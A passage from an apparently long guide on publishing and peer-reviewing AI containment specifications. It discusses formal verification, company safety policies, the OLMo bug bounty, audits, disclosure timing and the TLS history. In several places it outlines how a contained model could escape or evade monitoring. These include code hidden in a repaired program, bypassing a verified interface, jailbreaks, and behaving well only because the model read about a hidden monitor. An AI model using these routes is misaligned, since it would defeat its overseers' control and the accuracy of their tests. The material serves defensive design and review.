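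Another reviewer might object that the period covered by claim 1 ends when the operator has wiped the machine. The repaired program has already left by then, and somebody will presumably run it on a connected computer. If the model hid code in the program to open a connection, the model's work reaches the internet without violating claim 1. The author could extend the period, or add a numbered assumption that nobody runs a repaired program on a connected computer until an expert has inspected it. Reviewers could then ask how likely the expert is to notice the hidden code.

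The original sentence specifies no test or time period for reviewers to criticise. If they raised the same worries, the author could reply that the server, not the agent, had reached the internet, or that the agent was no longer running when the program opened its connection. Each reply fits an ordinary meaning of "reach", so the discussion would probably turn into a dispute about what the word means.

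### When the argument is a formal proof

Even a good red team can try only some of the things a model might do, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) produced such a proof for an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file. They assumed nothing about the model's honesty, training or ability, and required the framework to behave safely whatever the model output.

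The framework accepts only actions of certain fixed types. Each action leads to a "boundary event", such as reading a file. If an action is refused, its event has no effect. A policy, Π(s, a, e, s′), determines whether a step is acceptable, given the state before it (s), the action (a), the event (e) and the state afterwards (s′).

The proof uses a simple abstract model of the framework and a more detailed one:

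1. In the abstract model, every step obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. The two models start in matching states. For every step the detailed model can take, the abstract model has a matching step with the same action, a corresponding event and a matching state afterwards.
3. Whenever the abstract step obeys its policy, the matching detailed step obeys the detailed policy.

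Reasoning one step at a time from the start then shows that every run of the detailed model obeys the policy. Moon and Varshney checked this for a small framework called PocketFlow, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their policy lets an agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps.

The theorem covers only events in the model. To extend it to a running system, Moon and Varshney must assume what they call effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface and appears as one of the modelled events. If the agent can open a connection some other way, for instance through a flaw in the operating system, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover that connection. A specification should list effect exclusivity as a separate numbered assumption,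 because the whole guarantee depends on it.

The paper lists three ways a deployed system could still fail. The proof linking the two models might fail, in which case Dafny rejects it. An effect might bypass the interface, or the policy might not express what people wanted. A reviewer who accepts the proof should therefore concentrate on possible bypasses and the policy.

A reviewer can look for bypasses by listing everything the agent's process could affect and checking whether each route goes through the interface. The paper's list of what its theorem doesn't cover includes direct calls from Python, existing access to files or the network, operating system kernel flaws, and hardware faults. Moon and Varshney recommend adding an ordinary sandbox beneath the framework, but nobody has proved those sandboxes secure. The paper mentions Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for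 nearly a decade.

They also gave the running Python version a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the interface, but the test relied on the framework's own records, so it couldn't detect effects that bypassed them.

The policy deserves at least as much suspicion. If the listed tools include a general command line, the guarantee is no stronger than the restrictions on that command line. In the library example, the policy would permit a request to the server, so even a perfect proof wouldn't answer the objection about the server. This kind of policy also can't rule out the model deceiving or persuading the operator, because it doesn't deal with the meaning of what the model writes.

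A policy can even be empty without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write parts of the formal specifications, starting from a template. The template had no field for the sensitive effects of one of the two programs they tested. When the language model could see that program's code, it noticed the mismatch and left the nearest field blank. The safety rule then applied to an empty list, so it was true whatever the program did. Dafny accepted the result, and so did all three of the checks they had built to catch weak specifications. (When the language model couldn't see the code, it used the template's field as a stand-in, and the rule had something to check.)

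Another proposed check is whether every safety rule applies to something. Human reviewers can make the same check by asking the author to show, for each claim, a run in which the safeguard had something to block.

### What AI companies have offered as proof

Published company policies contain little of this kind of argument. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) assessed the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each document from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The team published its reasons and the relevant quotations for every score, so a company can dispute any of them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%,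 and the median was 18%.

One criterion was proof that a company's containment measures are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" to mean information security that stops outsiders from stealing a model or the model from copying itself elsewhere, so the scores don't cover everything that boxing involves. To score above 50%, a company had to show in advance that its measures would meet the security threshold it had set for a given level of danger, or at least give evidence with confidence levels. A process for collecting such proof earned partial credit.

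| Score | Companies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Amazon | Uses formal methods to verify some of its measures |
| 25% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Test their measures, but offer no advance proof that they suffice |
| 10% | Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | Barely acknowledge the criterion |
| 0% | Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | Do not address it |

So none of the twelve had published the proof, and some had not given reviewers a clear claim to test either. OpenAI described its security measures for models of "High" capability in detail, but scored 10% on stating the security threshold those measures must meet. Magic undertook to make stealing its models "extremely difficult" for non-state actors, but a theft would not necessarily show that it had broken that promise.

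Companies also said little about their assumptions. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on how well it stated the assumptions behind its safeguards against losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 50%, Meta 25%, and the other ten 10% or less. No company scored above 25% on having outsiders verify that its containment measures suffice.

These figures describe documents, so a company with excellent security but a short policy would score badly. The researchers also checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. A company-wide policy also differs from a specification for one test environment. The companies may have detailed specifications that they keep private, but outsiders can't check those for false assumptions.

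### The OLMo exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty for finding flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The bounty targeted OLMo's model card, the document describing what the model is for and how well it performs. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so participants had to show that OLMo departed from its card. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet, and told a packed room that the hackers would fail to find flaws.

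Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, which made it hard to report only the failures. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

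Most rejected reports failed at the first stage of review, often because they gave only one example of a kind of failure the panel already knew about. A language model's answers vary, so a single bad answer might be chance rather than a systematic fault. Many participants were used to ordinary software security, where one working demonstration is enough, and these rejections frustrated some of them.

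The panel changed the rules on the first day. It began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then sent in many single jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and at the end of that day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer complained about the early rejections and then about the new rule, but he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments.

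One failure may well be enough to refute a containment claim, depending on what the claim says. A single confirmed leak refutes the claim that no data will ever leave the test network, but it proves very little against the claim that leaks will happen in fewer than one run in a thousand. The author should decide which kind of claim to make before the review opens, so that the judges don't have to invent the standard while reports are coming in.

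The exercise also changed the documentation. The card stated that OLMo would support all common uses, and a policy researcher pointed out that this could include legal advice. The researcher then showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The panel amended the card to exclude legal advice. The Allen Institute had already ruled it out in another document, which the participants hadn't received.

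McGregor and colleagues expect the amendment to prevent harm among responsible users, and it was probably the right response for a chatbot. A similar amendment would be less reassuring in a containment design, because the adversary there is the model, and a disclaimer doesn't restrain it. When an author answers an objection by narrowing a claim, reviewers should check whether the design has also improved.

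Adding exclusions one at a time also means the author can't exclude a bad use until somebody discovers it. The author can instead list what the system supports and exclude everything else. McGregor and colleagues favour some combination of the two for language models, whose uses are hard to list. A contained system has far fewer legitimate channels, so its author can usually list them all and forbid the rest, as in claim 1.

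OLMo worked with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. While judging reports, the panel discovered that when the filter detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than refusing it automatically. This was more permissive than the panel had expected and made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see how the filter was set up. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation has to cover the whole system as people use it, since a description of the model alone would miss such details.

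### Withholding details and letting auditors check them

The public specification can omit passwords, exact firewall rules, network addresses and the patterns that trigger a monitor, but it should include a claim about what each omitted item does.

For example, the author could withhold the firewall's rule file but publish the claim that the firewall lets the model's machine contact only the library server. The author could also keep a tripwire's method secret but claim that it halts the run within two seconds of any unexpected code starting. Public reviewers can then ask whether two seconds is fast enough, but somebody with private access has to check whether the tripwire reacts that quickly.

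Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system for doing this at leading AI companies. Independent auditors would see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. The authors define four assurance levels, with rough and very uncertain costs:

| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
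| 1 | Use of the model and limited internal information, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2 | Deeper access to systems, records and staff, for months | About $1 million or more | Problems in anything they didn't sample; hidden systems |
| 3 | Full access with continuous monitoring, for years | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
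| 4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, while levels 3 and 4 still needed research. But level 1 is too weak for a withheld configuration, because auditors at that level largely take the company's word for how things work. They could read that a test machine has no internet access and never discover that it does, which is the mistake Anthropic and its contractor made. At level 2, auditors gather their own evidence and check that the systems they examine are the ones the company uses, but they still might not sample the one machine with the wrong setting.

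A company can give auditors this access without handing over copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under non-disclosure agreements. They also mention "clean rooms", isolated environments that companies already use to examine each other's confidential data before a merger. The company shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could prepare for them next time. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version.

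An audit can also go out of date quickly. A new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even when the model stays the same, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. For a containment specification, the auditor should at least record which configuration they examined and when. If the laboratory later changes the firewall rules, it should treat claim 1 as unchecked until someone rechecks it.

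These prices are for audits of large companies, and few people who publish a single containment design could afford them. A smaller laboratory could pay an outside engineer, under a non-disclosure agreement, to check the withheld files and the actual machines against the published claims. This would give much less assurance than a full audit, but an engineer who tried to open an outside connection from every test machine would have a good chance of finding one that was still online.

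## Publishing now or waiting for the revised version

An author who has drafted all eight parts of a specification usually knows that some of them are weak. If they publish anyway, critics may find a fatal flaw before the author builds further on the design. Changes are also quicker at this stage. For example, moving the traffic recorder in claim 1 takes a minute in a document and perhaps a day in a finished test network.

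Reviewers of an early draft will spend some of their time on flaws the author would have fixed anyway, and some reviewers won't return to read the revised version. Publication also reveals the design to attackers, possibly including the AI it is meant to contain.

### A rule for deciding

The following rule, which is this reference's own illustration and not an established formula, puts these gains and costs into hours. Publish early if

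p × W > A + H

- p is the chance that early review finds a flaw that voids further work.
- W is the work this would save.
- A is the reviewer effort wasted on faults the author would have mended anyway.
- H is the expected harm from exposing the design.

Suppose the laboratory with the software-repair test plans to spend 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, building its test network before it revises the specification. It expects ten reviewers to waste four hours each, so A is 40, and it estimates H at 20. Early review therefore takes 60 hours in total, and the laboratory should publish now if p is above 60 ÷ 480, or one in eight, and wait if p is below that. Early review saves an expected 144 hours if p is 0.3, but only 48 if p is 0.1.

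The probability p is the chance that a fatal flaw exists multiplied by the chance that these reviewers would find it if it does. If the chance of a fatal flaw is 40%, p is 0.3 with reviewers who would catch it 75% of the time and 0.1 with reviewers who would catch it 25% of the time. The same draft can therefore be worth showing to some reviewers but not to others.

W shrinks as building continues. After six weeks, only 240 hours are left to save, so p has to exceed 0.25. The author can reduce A at any time by listing, under known weaknesses, the faults they already plan to fix, so that nobody needs to report them.

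### What the rule leaves out

The author has to estimate p, and Schneier's law suggests that their estimate will be too low. They would do better to get an estimate from someone who has found flaws in similar designs.

Measuring H in hours hides how bad the harm could be. Twenty hours might mean an almost certain nuisance or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 20,000-hour disaster, and a laboratory could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. Publication is also permanent, while an author who waits can still publish next month. That irreversibility is a fairly good reason to wait when nobody has much idea what H is.

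The hours also belong to different people. The author saves W, but the reviewers lose A, and a volunteer who wastes an evening may not volunteer again, which would leave fewer readers for the version that the laboratory actually uses. However, W leaves out the work saved by any other laboratories that were about to make the same mistake.

Catching a flaw in early review also saves the full W only if the author would otherwise have missed it until they finished building. If they would have noticed it in the second week, early review saves two weeks of work.

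### TLS: repairing after release

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the main standard for encrypting internet connections, such as those between browsers and websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards, has tried both approaches with it. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, a doctoral thesis by van der Merwe (2018), describes the process up to version 1.2 as "design, release, break, patch". Researchers announced attacks on the finished standard, and the task force's working group responded with a recommendation, an extension or a change to the next version.

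The patches often didn't last. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on the encoding that TLS's predecessor used for encrypted secrets. The group added a countermeasure to TLS 1.0 the next year but kept the weak encoding through version 1.2 so that new software could still connect to old. Researchers revived the attack several times. In TLS 1.1 the group knowingly left a small leak in the timing of responses because it believed nobody could exploit it. Researchers exploited it in 2013, and the full fix took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a software library that implements TLS. In 2014 a variant of a flaw found in 2009 got past the official fix.

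A flaw could remain on the internet after a new version of the standard removed it, because websites kept supporting old versions. In February 2018, around 90% of the websites in one large survey still supported TLS 1.0, a version from 1999.

### TLS 1.3: analysing the drafts

For TLS 1.3, the group changed the order to "design, break, fix, release". It started drafting in the spring of 2014 and asked researchers to look for weaknesses before it settled the text. The standard went through 28 drafts (*It Takes a Village*, 2025) and came out in August 2018 (*The Era of TLS 1.3*, 2019).

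One flaw arose around draft 7, when the group adapted a protocol from academic researchers. The researchers had assumed that servers would hold a kind of certificate that few servers had, so the group added a step in which the server signed its own long-term key. An attacker who gained access to the server's signing function just once could then have impersonated the server for a long time. The group changed the signature to cover fresh information from each client, which made the protocol somewhat slower.

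Van der Merwe and three colleagues analysed draft 10 with Tamarin, a program that automatically checks whether a protocol has its claimed security properties. They expected the group to add a feature that would let a client prove its identity after the connection had opened, so they included it in their model. They found that an attacker could have used the feature to impersonate a client. The group fixed this flaw before adding the feature in draft 11. Another team had analysed draft 10 at about the same time and found it secure, presumably because the feature wasn't officially in the draft yet. An author who publishes early should therefore list planned additions alongside the current design, since reviewers may otherwise check only the current design.

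Around draft 18, another team described how an attacker could replay data that a client sends at the start of a connection. The draft had never claimed to prevent replays, and the group responded by adding warnings. An analysis of draft 21 found that many of the protocol's modes met their goals, but the later identity check could still behave unexpectedly.

None of these flaws voided the protocol. Under a strict reading of p × W, finding them saved nothing, which can't be right given how much work it took to repair the older versions. The rule needs another term for flaws that are quick to fix in a draft but slow to fix later. Suppose the laboratory's design probably has three such flaws, reviewers have an even chance of finding each one, and each would take 60 more hours to repair after building than in the draft. That adds 90 hours to the expected gain. With p at 0.1, the total rises from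 48 to 138 hours, and the laboratory should publish after all.

Reviewers of TLS 1.3 also returned for later drafts, which is encouraging. The team that analysed draft 10 added a member and adapted its model for draft 21, and a team that had studied draft 5 came back for draft 10. The group developing the protocol gave researchers reasons to return by holding workshops with them, separating two parts of the protocol in a way that made proofs easier, and changing the text in response to what they found. Researchers could also publish their analyses at leading conferences. Someone who reviews a small laboratory's containment design gets much less out of the work.

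The comparison with earlier versions doesn't isolate the effect of early release, because by 2014 researchers had much better tools and far more interest in TLS than in 2008. Van der Merwe thinks the old process was natural given what was available then. The thesis dates from May 2018, before the final standard, and van der Merwe had co-written two of the analyses praised in it. Still, the repeated failure of patches to TLS 1.2 and earlier is good evidence that late repairs are difficult when many people already depend on a design.

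A draft can go into service before it is final. *The Era of TLS 1.3* reports that Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for other sites, offered TLS 1.3 to customers from September 2016. Only 0.06% of Cloudflare's connections used it in December 2017, but 5–6% did by May 2018. An author should estimate H from who is running the draft, whatever its official status.

### A benchmark released at version 0.5

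MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released a draft of its AI safety benchmark, a standard set of prompts that test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote that the draft "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They published it to explain their approach and get comments.

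They backed up this warning by hiding the names of the models they had tested, so nobody could use the draft to choose between products. They also named five aspects they especially wanted comments on, including the list of hazards, how they wrote prompts and the grading system. Critics could then focus on parts that could still change, which keeps A down.

Version 1.0, called AILuminate, was due by the end of 2024 and launched in early December, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). The draft listed 13 hazard categories and tested seven. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for 12, with elections moved into a wider category for specialised advice. The new version also had a five-step grading scale and two sets of prompts, one for practice and one hidden.

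Ghosh and colleagues say they built on feedback from version 0.5, but it is hard to tell how much outsiders contributed. The hidden prompts, for example, were probably not a critic's idea, since Vidgen and colleagues had already written that future versions would probably not be fully open and that they might withhold a random part of the prompts. An author who wants to learn whether early release was worthwhile should record which comment led to which change, as Cohen partly did when he credited Christiano for the new prior.

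Publishing the draft also exposed all 43,090 of MLCommons's prompts, and no revision could undo that. Anybody can train a model on them. To make the prompts safe enough to publish, Vidgen and colleagues left out specialised terms about hazards, and they admitted that this made the tests less effective. So reviewers were judging a weaker benchmark than the team could have written in private.

AILuminate still has weaknesses. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored it and 25 other benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading users, and found significant risk in every one. They gave AILuminate credit for restricting how often developers can run it and for keeping its automatic judge private. Several of them had helped to write AILuminate.

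### When disclosure helps the defenders

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire (2001) sets out to explain how soldiers can be right to hide their defences and cryptographers right to publish theirs. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but badly once trespassers can try again, learn from each attempt and tell one another where the pit is. Attacks on firewalls, mass-market software and encryption take little effort and can be repeated, so hidden traps soon stop working there. Openness also pushes owners to repair weaknesses, which makes a system stronger over time.

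A contained AI could be an attacker that starts fresh each time or one that learns from its failures. If the operator wipes the hardware after each run and no run can signal to another, every attempt is close to a first attempt, and secrets stay useful. Babcock and colleagues included both precautions among their requirements in 2016, for other reasons. But if the developer uses the runs to train the model, it may learn from every failed attempt, and a hidden trap will quickly lose its effectiveness.

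Swire also distinguished the pit from a hidden camera. An attacker who sees another fall into a pit learns where it is, but an attacker can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing. A tripwire that halts the run is more like a pit, and a log that the operator reads afterwards is more like a camera. An author who wants to keep only a few secrets should probably hide the logging rather than the tripwires.

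In 2004 Swire turned these ideas into a grid that sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it. The last column here applies the grid to containment.

| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The boundary and assumptions of a design nobody has built |
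| Military | High | Low | The patterns that trigger a tripwire |
| Information sharing | High | High | A serious weakness in a design that several laboratories use |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The fact that the model runs in a virtual machine |

A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog objected that Swire underestimates how hard it is to work out what attackers learn from each attack. A defender who thinks attackers learn less than they do will make bad decisions. The same difficulty affects H in the release rule.

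Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. Researchers had borrowed their answer from software security, where openness usually helps the defence because programmers can fix most flaws in weeks and send the fix to every user. Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits instead. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and no patch can stop people trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research harms security more than it helps.

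Applying their framework to a containment design means asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

The answers favour publishing a design that nobody has built yet. Attackers have nothing to attack, and the author can make most fixes by editing the document. Those revisions also make some of what attackers learned from the draft out of date. The main exception is the operator, because a design that depends on someone resisting persuasion has the same kind of weakness as the telephone call, and editing the document won't fix it.

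If a laboratory publishes a design it already uses, attackers can use what they learn immediately. Fixing a flaw may mean stopping tests, rebuilding the network and retraining staff, and every laboratory that copied the design has to do the same. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch point out in *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010) that attackers need only one error, while defenders have to find them all. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, although the total number of attacks stayed the same. The effect was stronger in periods when people reported many flaws. A design document helps attackers less directly than a report of a specific flaw, so these results probably overstate the danger of publishing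 one. They still suggest that a laboratory should have people free to make repairs on the day it publishes.

Containment is unusual because a model inside the boundary may discover much of the layout by itself, while an outside critic can learn it only from the author. Publishing the parts the model can discover therefore helps critics more than it helps the model. This argument doesn't extend to things the model can't observe from inside, such as the monitor and the operator's routine, so those parts need the most thought before release.

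### If the AI has read the specification

A later model may learn a published containment design in training, and a laboratory may then use the same design to contain that model. The model could learn from claim 1 that the red team's test lasts 48 hours and that the recorder records only the traffic between two machines.

The published review may be more useful than the specification for breaking containment, because it collects the best attacks that able critics could think of and identifies those the author hasn't answered.

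This risk is best documented for benchmarks. Vidgen and colleagues treated it as a well-established concern that published test questions end up in training data, so that a model repeats correct answers while remaining unsafe. McGregor, Lu and colleagues warned in 2025 that sharing a benchmark makes this more likely, and that scores then stop matching what models can do.

This evidence supports only the first step of the argument, that published text gets into models. To exploit a published design, a model would also have to recall a document it may have seen only a few times, recognise that it is contained by that design, and find a way round it. Those steps are still largely conjecture, though they become more plausible as models improve.

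The standard reply, following Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a design that depends on secrecy is weak anyway. Claim 1, for example, is supposed to hold "even if the model has read this specification". If it does, a model gains nothing by reading the document. Otherwise, the laboratory needs to know that the claim is false, and public review is one of the cheaper ways to find out.

This reply works well for containment barriers but less well for tests of behaviour. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a model will tamper with its logs when it thinks nobody is watching. A model that has read about the hidden monitor may behave well for that reason alone. In that case, no data leaves the network and the containment meets its specification, but the laboratory has learned nothing about the model's honesty. Babcock and colleagues worry that an AI would have an incentive to pass its tests,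 and publication makes this concern more serious because the model can read what the test is.

An author can therefore publish the walls of a containment design with some confidence, but should be more careful with anything that works only if the model doesn't expect it. In Swire's example of trespassers, a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks makes the attackers' map useless. A laboratory can partly solve the problem in the same way by changing its tripwires and monitoring after each release, so that what a model learned about them in training is out of date.

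The developer also has an advantage that few defenders have, because it chooses its own model's training data. The author can put a unique phrase in every copy of the specification and its review, and the developer can remove any page containing that phrase from the training data. Summaries and news reports will lack the phrase, so this only reduces the risk. MLCommons asks developers not to train on its benchmark and to retract their results if they find its data in their training sets. A laboratory could make a similar promise about its containment tests, and repeat any behavioural test whose design might have been in the model's training data.

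A model trained before the design is published can't have learned it in training, so publication does little harm to tests of that model but more to tests of later models, which may have learned it. Publishing an early draft gives the text more time to spread, but some of it will be out of date by the time anyone builds the system.

### Between publishing and waiting

The author can show the draft to a private circle first. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance of a fatal flaw, and a few trusted experts would find it half the time. Then p is 0.2, and the expected saving is 96 hours with very little exposure. If the experts find nothing, the chance that a fatal flaw remains falls to 25%. If public reviewers would catch it three times in four, p is then about 0.19 and the expected saving is 90 hours, which still exceeds 60. A should also be lower by then, since the experts will have reported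 the obvious faults. But the calculation treats the two groups as independent. A circle of friends who share the author's assumptions may miss the same flaws as the author, and their approval would then be weak evidence that the design is sound.

A marked draft is public from the start but includes a warning about how it should not be used. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark is a good example, with a warning, anonymous results and a list of open questions. A containment draft could also warn against using the design to hold a real model yet. MLCommons also requires anyone who reports a result to give the version number and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. Cohen did something similar more simply, by posting on a forum first and using a citable archive later.

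Release in parts means publishing some of the design and withholding or delaying the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the options one by one, because basic ideas, detailed results, code and finished tools help different people. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, holding back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version and published it to show that holding back was pointless. Their argument applies to anything others can reproduce from public information, but much less to the trigger settings of one laboratory's tripwires, which nobody can deduce from a general description.

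Vidgen and colleagues considered several variations, including withholding certain types of prompt and delaying release by a fixed period such as six months. MLCommons used partial release again for a later benchmark of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. MLCommons says in its FAQ that it keeps the attack prompts private and reports results without naming the models.

Delaying publication makes sense when a containment design is already in use. The laboratory can show the specification to selected reviewers in private, fix the flaws they find, and set a publication date that leaves enough time for the repairs. It should announce that date at the start, because otherwise it could keep postponing publication to make more fixes.

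## Making the review citable and finding reviewers

Cohen replaced the prior in his design twice within a year of posting it. Anyone who cites Christiano's precomputation objection now has to say that it was about the first version, or readers will check it against the wrong formula. Other people can rely on a criticism only if four things stay fixed:

- The version criticised, as a copy that nobody can change.
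- The text of the criticism. If a critic can edit it later, the author may seem to have answered a point nobody made.
- The critic's name and the date, which show who found the flaw first and whether they found it before the repair. A lasting pseudonym will do, and one of Cohen's four prizewinners used one.
- The author's reply, including any change to the design. Without it, a later reader can't tell a refuted objection from an ignored one.

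### Where to publish

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that leads to a document even if its web address changes. Zenodo, a general archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives every version of a document its own DOI. People publishing containment designs are more likely to think of arXiv, a forum or a code repository such as GitHub, but each has a different weakness.

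| Place | Permanence | Versions | Ease of comment | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive with DOIs | High | A DOI for each | Poor; critics usually have to post elsewhere | Light |
| arXiv | High | Numbered, and all stay public | No comments on the site | Moderators can refuse a paper |
| Forum thread | Depends on the site and the author, who can edit | Readers usually see only the latest | Very easy | Varies; some forums reject AI-written posts |
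| Code repository | Depends on the owner, who can delete it | An exact record of every change | Easy for programmers | None |

arXiv has become harder to use for this purpose. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on its blog, announced that the computer science section would accept position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A containment specification with no proof or experiment could easily look like a position paper to a moderator. arXiv said it was mostly enforcing old rules, 404 Media reported, because language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write". It also bans authors for a year if they clearly haven't checked a language model's output, for instance if they cite papers that don't exist. Submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March, more than double the 2020 figure, according to Times Higher Education's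 *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*.

An author can combine these places by putting the specification in an archive that assigns it a DOI and holding the discussion on a forum, where people will comment. When the review closes, the author deposits a copy of the whole thread in the archive as a second document. Critics can then cite their own comments even if the forum shuts down.

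### How the Copernicus journals do it

Some scientific journals have combined permanence with discussion for 25 years. The publisher Copernicus produces 19 journals for the European Geosciences Union, and the oldest of those with public review, *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, started in 2001. Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics' *Interactive public discussion, peer review, and publication in ACP* sets out the procedure:

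1. An editor checks that the manuscript is within the journal's scope and meets a basic standard.
2. The journal posts the manuscript with a DOI and opens a six-week discussion. At least two referees normally comment, anonymously if they wish. Any other scientist who registers can comment too, but only under their own name.
3. The authors answer every comment, at the latest within six weeks of the discussion closing. For each one they give the comment, their response and the change they made to the manuscript.
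4. They submit a revised manuscript, normally four to eight weeks after the discussion closes.
5. The editor accepts it, rejects it or consults referees again.
6. The journal publishes the final paper with a link to the original manuscript and the discussion.

Every comment has its own DOI, so a critic can cite a single objection and a reader can follow it to the reply and the revised text. The three-part answer in step 3 is the easiest feature for a containment author to copy. It would have shown readers what happened to Cohen's worry about counting states.

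The process attracts more volunteers than most journals get, though still not many. In *Multi-Stage Open Peer Review*, Pöschl (2012) wrote that about one paper in five received a comment from someone other than the authors and the chosen referees, compared with 1–2% at journals that allowed comments only after peer review or had no online comments. In *Review of interactive open-access publishing with community-based open peer review*, Ervens, Carslaw and colleagues (2025) found that volunteers wrote about 5% of all comments across the 19 journals, with a range of 3% to 17%. The two figures are consistent, since the papers Pöschl described averaged four comments each, and one volunteer comment for every five papers would be about 5% of the total.

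So even here, most of the review comes from people an editor asked. Controversial papers are the exception. A 2016 article by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues drew 110 comments, and 26 people took part besides the first author, referees and editor.

Pöschl helped found the journal, and Ervens and Carslaw run it, so their praise for its quality needs more caution than their comment counts, which anyone can check. According to *Open peer review at four STEM journals*, *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* is less transparent than it claims because referees can hide their names. About three in four referee comments were anonymous in 2012. Anonymity is tolerable when an editor knows who the referees are, but in a small containment review with no editor, an anonymous supporter could be the author or one of the author's colleagues.

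### What happens to most preprints

A preprint is a paper shared before peer review. In *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023) looked at all 52,736 preprints posted in 2020 on two servers for biology and medicine. After seven and a half months on average, 7.3% had at least one comment. In the sample they read closely, the median comment was 43 words long. Of the 1,125 comments from outsiders about a preprint's content, 62% contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 9% openly questioned a conclusion and about 2% offered new data or analysis.

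An earlier study, *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, covered 1,983 preprints that each had exactly one comment. The preprints' own authors wrote 31% of those comments, and 12% of the rest were full reviews.

More than half of the researchers surveyed for *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* had received feedback on their preprints, but only about 17% had received any on the server itself, and most of the feedback was not public. An author who gets a good objection by email should ask the sender for permission to publish it, so that others can cite it and check the reply.

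No comparable count seems to exist for AI safety forums. Even Cohen's busy thread depended mainly on two readers.

A DOI doesn't show whether anybody has reviewed a text. The Copernicus journals assign one when a manuscript's discussion opens, before the referees post their reports, and the manuscript keeps its DOI even if the editor later rejects it. A reader who wants to know whether experts have checked a containment specification should look for signed reports on that exact version and for the author's replies.

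### AI-written proposals

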